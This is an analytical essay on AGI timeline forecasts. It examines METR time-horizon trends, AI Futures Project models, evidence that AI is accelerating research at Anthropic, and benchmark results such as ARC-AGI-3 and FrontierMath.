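In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. For models since 2024, the new doubling time was 89 days. This estimate covers a short period and a small number of models, so a few unusually good releases could shift it. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The correction has little effect on the doubling time. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double 8.2 times in two years. Cutting the final horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen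 the doubling time to about 93 days.

Two members of the AI Futures Project estimated slower growth after looking at the new figures and at how newly tested models compared with the trend. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and Eli Lifland put it at 4.5 months.

The last year of data fits the faster estimates. The 2025 paper gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. If the seven-month trend had continued, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of roughly 6 hours. In May 2026, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The o3 and Mythos estimates come from different versions of the test, but that probably doesn't explain why the new one is so far above the trend.

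Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026. A working year of 50 forty-hour weeks is 2,000 hours, and a twelfth of that is a working month of 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 for a month, and log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7 for a year.

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait.

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
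| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimates, for models since 2024 | About 10 months | 1.7 years |
| About 4 months | The AI Futures Project's reading of METR's data, April 2026 | 14 months | 28 months |
| About 7 months | METR's original trend, for models from 2019 to early 2025 | 2 years | 4 years |

If the fastest trend continues, AI would succeed at month-long tasks half the time by early 2027, while the slowest trend would not bring it to the same success rate on year-long tasks until 2030.

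### Why a horizon is not a date for AGI

Few employers would keep a worker who failed at half of their assigned tasks. At 80% success, the best horizon on record in April 2026 was 1.5 hours. Reaching a working month from there takes 6.8 doublings, compared with 3.4 at 50% success. At four months per doubling, that means waiting 27 months instead of 14. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. If β were 1, the curve would imply that a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 10 minutes at 99%.

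The tasks also come mostly from programming and related work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but starting from different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of office work is a hundredth of the one for software, AI is 6.6 doublings behind in that work, which is more than two years if the horizon doubles every four months.

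Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR times are new to the project, and someone who knows the code would often be faster. METR reports that the AI agents it tests do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

The starting value is also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, too few harder ones remain to show where its success rate falls to 50%. Every wait in the table is one doubling time too long if the true value last spring was 32 hours, and one doubling time too short if it was 8 hours.

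There is also no agreed horizon that equals AGI. A month seems a natural choice because many office projects take about that long, but a year seems natural too, and choosing a year instead adds 3.6 doublings. Some jobs consist of thousands of short tasks, while others depend on relationships that take a decade to build. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that readers had taken METR's study as confirmation of AGI within five years, although it provided little evidence about AGI except against the most aggressive forecasts. The complaint about misreading still holds, but the evidence against aggressive forecasts is weaker now because the trend has sped up.

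### How the AI Futures Project gets a date

The AI Futures Project deals with the missing threshold by forecasting a narrower milestone than AGI, the "automated coder". This is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model estimates when companies will have enough "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to build one.

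It first used METR's trend to set that level. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, initially assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the doubling time he assumes, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

From 1.5 hours, a 2,000-hour horizon is 10.4 doublings away. At a steady four months each, that leads to autumn 2029, yet Kokotajlo's median in April was mid-2028. The model can reach an earlier date because it allows successive doublings to get shorter. How much shorter is a matter of judgement, with drastic effects. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the total for any number of doublings never exceeds

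4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The horizon would become infinite in just over three years. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project lists this sensitivity among the method's "huge weaknesses" and doubts whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is 2 today, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026.

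| Assumption changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| The extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Today's uplift is only 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

The last row uses the lower end of the range from a METR study, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a minimum. METR thought the result was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

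The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The project lengthens this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the company's usual trend. But the two figures come from different surveys. The 1.25 was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 was a geometric mean. People are also poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. Kokotajlo makes some allowance for this by using five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who sense slower growth.

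A third method extrapolates from revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first achieved an automated coder, and extend the trend to that figure.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same few people chose the inputs for each method. The project admits that they may have unconsciously leaned towards the answers they already believed, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift numbers.

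### The newest medians

The project's forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind the group's scenario *AI 2027* did, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 reported the new dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. He attributed the delay to shortages of power, data centres and chips, but that was not the main reason the forecasters gave.

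In October 2026, newspapers were still repeating 2034 as Kokotajlo's forecast. That date was for superintelligence, and the project had revised its forecasts twice by then. In April, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the group's timelines shortened slightly. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, thought his model's output was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

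The November update is far more dramatic. Its main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the project's forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027. Such a system could presumably also write the company's software, so the forecast implies an automated coder by about the same date. The 35–65% chance before 2028 is for a later milestone, AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what most people mean by AGI.

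They changed their minds mainly because of a METR investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company had made about two years' worth of progress in one, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

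The forecasters responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that match the new figure, which gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves the least weight, because it relies on outcomes that were unlikely under a model that had just failed a test, and because METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up at Anthropic were anywhere between 1.3 and 3. The forecasters say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

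The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The project made this explicit in August. Before then, it was unclear whether the forecasts allowed for government intervention. The assumption has become more important since Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on all the leading laboratories to slow down together.

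### What could slow the trend

Money is the simplest limit on the growth of training runs. If the largest run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, it would reach $300 billion in a little over five years. That is about 1% of American GDP and close to the ceiling in Cotra's report. A company could continue only if its earlier models had earned enough, or if investors believed that the next ones would.

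Chips and electricity are harder to obtain quickly, because factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and his co-authors examined the limits set by power, chip production, data and the delays in moving information around huge computer clusters. They concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. If they are right, growth can physically continue for several more years, which is long enough for most of the extrapolations above. Forecasts that depend on the trend lasting until 2040 are much less well supported.

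Data may also run short, because there is only so much good human writing. Companies increasingly train models on text and exercises that other models produce. Lifland notes that the AI Futures model does not include data separately and assumes that it improves along with algorithms. He suspects that including data separately would make the forecast dates a bit later, at least if synthetic data proves hard to rely on. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow.

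Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks much of the recent speed of AI progress came from a gain companies can make only once. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he looks at reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Companies spent very little on this at first, so they could multiply that spending many times without adding much to the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the training budget, another tenfold increase would raise the total cost greatly.

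The returns from reinforcement learning are also poor. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that a model needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to gain what it would get from 100 times more computation while answering. But the company pays for that extra computation every time somebody asks a question. Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning and predicts that METR's trend will slow in 2026 or 2027, although its author's median forecast is still three years to AGI.

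Ord's explanation of the fast period is plausible, but the slowdown had not appeared at Anthropic by October 2026. METR found faster progress there without faster growth in training compute, and saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR has little confidence in this last finding, having changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check it.

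In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. METR's data don't rule out a slowdown or plateau. METR fits an exponential curve because it sees no sign of slowing so far, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost the same.

Even a moderate slowdown could delay the projected date by more than a year. If the horizon doubles every four months for one more year and every eight months after that, it would take 44 months to grow from 16 hours to a working year, instead of 28. Counting from spring 2026, it would reach a working year at the end of 2029 rather than in the summer of 2028.

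## Whether AI that does AI research will bring AGI sooner

AI progress could speed up if AI takes over part of the research, whereas most projections assume that it will continue at roughly the pace people have set so far. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round of research. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines.

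AI is very probably already speeding up research at Anthropic, which should bring AGI somewhat closer. It is much less clear whether this speedup can sustain itself, and the forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 depend heavily on that.

### How the loop works

To improve a model, researchers think of a change to its training, write the code, run an experiment, study the result and decide what to try next. Once enough changes have worked, the company trains a new model with them. If the new model is better at this work, the researchers get through their next ideas faster.

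Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff came to rely on AI. Until 2023 they wrote their code themselves. Then they began asking chatbots for snippets and pasting them in, and from 2025 they had agents that could write and edit entire files.

People disagree about how much of the work AI must do for a process to count as recursive self-improvement. The Indian Express reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its successor without any human intervention. A working group on the subject in October 2026, which included the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, soon had to ask whether a process counts if people still do some of the steps. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that this weaker version already seems to exist. So two people may agree on the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has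 begun or is years away.

### When the loop keeps itself going

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. A loop in which AI improves AI sustains itself only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one.

Suppose that every doubling of AI's capability makes research s times faster, and that the next doubling takes d times as much work. Then

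time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d / s

The doublings come faster and faster if s is larger than d, and slow down if s is smaller. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before.

| Months needed for | AI gives no help | Each doubling makes research 1.2 times faster | Each doubling makes research 2 times faster |
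|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| Third doubling | 27 | 19 | 7 |
| Fourth doubling | 41 | 23 | 5 |
| All four | 98 | 69 | 33 |

If each doubling makes research twice as fast, the loop grows. In theory, it would fit infinitely many doublings into 48 months, but in practice something, such as the supply of chips, would run out first. If each doubling makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the loop fades, but it still completes four doublings more than two years sooner than people would without AI.

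A loop therefore doesn't have to sustain itself to bring AGI sooner. People who argue about the subject often overlook this, and Anthropic apparently did too. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic's argument overlooked that substantial acceleration was possible before full automation.

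Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. If they are right, today's AI is closer to the fading loop.

Revenue also drives a slower loop, in which better models earn more money and companies spend it on computing power for the next ones. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. This loop could gradually relieve a shortage of computing power.

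### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Random Archivist's *2027*, an anonymous newsletter post, says that by August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every human workday.

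However, the figure measures how long agents run rather than what they produce, so an agent that spends three days on a dead end adds as much to it as one that finds something useful. OpenAI also defined the intern, measured the result and announced the success itself. The 2028 date is the company's target rather than a forecast.

The Random Archivist also reports that OpenAI rated a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" in self-improvement in its system card of 17 November 2026. It would be the first model OpenAI has released with that rating. In *AI #196*, thezvi confirms that OpenAI released the model with a card, but the account of the rating is second-hand and would need to be checked against the card.

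In one test the newsletter describes, Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model and cut the training time by 43% on average. A related model, GPT-6.2 Sol, cut it by 15%. These were short experiments, and many tricks that help a small model do little for a large one.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research work that its model Claude "leads". That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a clear weakness. The share also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and research would be only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. But Claude does help with most of the work it doesn't lead, so the actual speed-up could be higher.

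### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's investigation is the best evidence so far, mainly because outsiders carried it out. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, Infobae reports. METR's figure is higher because METR included models that the public hasn't seen.

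METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up in the AI Futures Project's estimate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that doesn't prove that AI was responsible. METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

The 1.9 figure has problems too. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and progress on those may be faster than on other tasks. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

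In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a far higher figure, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, with good reason. In a post on surveys of AI use, METR (2026) cites a finding that people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

Even if the 12 were accurate, the company wouldn't be progressing 12 times as fast. Suppose people spend half of a project thinking and programming, and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes only the thinking and programming 12 times as fast, the whole project becomes

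1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

The even split is invented, but it shows how a huge gain for each employee can shrink to something close to METR's figure.

Anthropic itself found that its pace had not undergone a sustained doubling. This conflicts with METR's result less than it seems to, since METR's figure of 1.9 is just short of a doubling and its range goes down to 1.3. But METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

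Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI was speeding up research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended removing evidence from the published report on the grounds that it could help others go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

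thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. thezvi was unimpressed by their surprise because the companies had been saying as much for months.

But a faster year doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace would have to keep rising even as improvements got harder to find. After 12 months, a runaway loop would look much the same as a single step up to a new steady pace. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

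### Following a recipe and choosing an experiment

AI can already do much of the routine work of building an AI model. Conitzer, using an ordinary account, asked a chatbot to train the largest language model it could. The chatbot trained one from a single prompt that gave no real detail about how to do it, then made some progress on improving the model. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it.

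A larger test, RSI Arena, gave ten leading AI agents a base language model, which had not been trained as an assistant, and a budget for experiments. The Random Archivist reports that all ten produced a working assistant. The best, by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median 76% of the gap between the base model and a reference assistant. That is impressive, but people already knew how to make such an assistant. To advance the field, a researcher has to choose which of many untested ideas is worth the computing power.

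A benchmark called TasteVal is designed to measure that judgement. On one of its measures, based on the computing power spent on experiments, performance has recently doubled about every three months. On a stricter one, the quality of the final result for a fixed budget, it doubled every 14.6 months. At those rates, a year would bring a 16-fold gain on the first measure and less than a 2-fold gain on the second. The date that anyone forecast for an automated researcher using TasteVal would therefore depend largely on which measure they thought mattered.

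Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on something closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), giving them the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and companies have released stronger models since.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws a similar conclusion from a larger body of work. He looks at data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and argues that real research is messier than benchmarks and that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it. The length of the real tasks that OpenAI's AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

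Naam and METR could both be right. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, and Naam objects that such tasks are unrepresentative. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable detail. If it did, outsiders could check whether its faster benchmark gains have carried over to its own research, which is the evidence most relevant to the loop.

### Laboratory staff and academics

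Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed, and found them divided over these questions. The group included seven people who worked at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Fifteen people distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI.

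Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen sceptical arguments fail first-hand, and one described regular discussions of the subject at work. An academic said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

As in the larger surveys, both groups have reasons to lean the way they do, and academics also earn respect by finding fault. We can therefore learn less about the loop from their disagreement than if both groups had looked at the same evidence.

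The view of 20 of the 25 participants can't be taken as the opinion of AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 didn't take part. They found some participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample probably included few people who consider the subject silly.

Seventeen participants thought that companies or governments would increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use, and this has held up well so far. A year later, METR needed scores from unreleased models to see the full acceleration at Anthropic. Forecasters who rely on public models may therefore notice a self-sustaining loop some months late.

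The participants did not agree on a date for automated research. In a September 2026 paper, 22 authors reported that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long research projects at around mid-2028. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* said AI might reach a similar milestone in under a decade if trends held.

### Where the forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 come from

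On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the military news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. This claim most likely came from the AI Futures Project's update of 10 November, in which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues reacted to METR's report of 5 November.

The group moved its dates later at the end of 2025, when Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. But in November 2026 the forecasters calculated that the acceleration METR had found was five months ahead of that scenario. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

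Other people reached similar dates. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The agreement among these forecasts is less impressive because they all depend on what Anthropic measured about itself or showed to one investigator.

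The headlines also treat two predictions as one. The AI Futures forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown, but they are much less sure that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by then. Predicting that such a researcher would lead to superintelligence requires assuming, as thezvi does, that it would quickly build something better.

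A self-sustaining loop depends on the same assumption. A superhuman AI researcher would have better ideas than people and write code faster, but it would still have to wait for experiments to run on the available chips. If those experiments became the main constraint, AI could take over the research in 2027 without producing superintelligence that year.

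## Test results and the claim that AGI has already arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though most forecasters assume that AGI is still to come. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

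He could point to impressive results. Astra got almost full marks on two tests on which the best AI had scored about 5% or less when the tests came out. But those tests cover puzzle games and mathematics, and Astra scores much lower on ordinary office work. On the public evidence, it doesn't yet meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 turn-based games without instructions, so players have to find out by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People who had never seen the games solved all of them. In its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation said this was the only test of its kind it knew of that AI had not yet mastered.

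The score depends on how few actions the AI needs. For each level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it earns

(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

so an AI that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A total of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that the AI finished 62.7% of the games.

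Scores rose quickly. The 1.5% in the table comes from Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the 30.2% comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at the March launch) | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
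| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

(The 0.5% is a figure that ARC Prize revised in April. The March version of the paper gave Opus 4.6 only 0.25% and put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 0.37%.)

Astra's two scores differ because the two set-ups handle the model's memory differently. In the standard set-up, the model loses its private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it chose to write. The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep that reasoning and condense it when it gets long. A person in the standard set-up would have to learn an unfamiliar game while forgetting every thought after each move, except what they had written down.

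Keeping Astra's reasoning mattered more than how much reasoning it did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Oddly, in the standard set-up it scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the notes, which the test doesn't erase.

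OpenAI had already objected to the standard set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, not the tripling in the title, so the two figures for Sol probably don't cover the same games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings open to every customer were fair but software built specifically for the benchmark was not allowed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

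That seems right. The 62.7% is the number to use for comparing companies, because every model runs under the same conditions. The 99.9% is better evidence on whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize believes, however, that a future AGI should manage without the help.

News sites compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without giving the context for either number, and The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had done the same. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* made the opposite mistake by warning that the scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization". ARC Prize describes a change in what the model could remember and doesn't mention prompts tuned to the games.

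A better reason for caution is that companies can now train for this kind of game. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic finished developing after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. Astra may also have been trained on similar puzzles.

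With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines. The human players were roughly 500 members of the public with no special talent for puzzles. ARC Prize compared Astra with the median among players who finished each level, which is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players that The Decoder described at launch.

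But the adapter run cost $18,817. The test set has at most 110 games, since 25 of the 135 are public, so the run cost at least $171 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they completed. Astra therefore cost at least nine times as much as a person, which would fail both the "more cheaply" condition in the AI Impacts surveys and the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the human cost.

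### From FrontierMath to the Riemann hypothesis

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics test by Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. According to the technology site QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later, which OpenAI rounds up to 98%. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

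The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, down from 50, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain very little of the rise. If errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, the launch score on the rest would have been about 9% (5% / 0.58).

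A test with known answers can't show whether AI can find something new. As evidence that it can, OpenAI offers its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth under these equations, or whether its speed can become infinite. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

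On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model produced it. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and an outside force acts on it, which the official problem allows. OpenAI claims to have settled statements C and D of the official formulation but doesn't intend to seek the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The proof leaves open the harder-sounding version with no outside force.

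OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. The computer checks only the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code and the paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution. OpenAI confirmed the mismatch, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, and says its models may have found two different proofs.

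So the result is probably correct, but people still need to check the paper's argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (September 2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) announces no award. The institute's rules require that at least two years pass after a solution appears in a qualifying publication and that mathematicians generally accept it, so a prize couldn't come before autumn 2028.

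A newer result has stronger verification. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which no person has read in full. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

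On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. This claim was much less secure because they had not released a data file that others need to check a key step.

These results matter to the question of AGI because hardly any human could have produced them. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, since a computer can check a proof without anyone having to judge whether it is useful. Part of a mathematician's job is also to explain results to colleagues. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of OpenAI's proof.

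Claude also had human help on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both companies used unreleased models for these proofs, so the results are stronger evidence about the laboratories' internal models than about Astra.

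### Office work and reliability

Astra's results look more ordinary on tests that resemble a working day. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives these scores:

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
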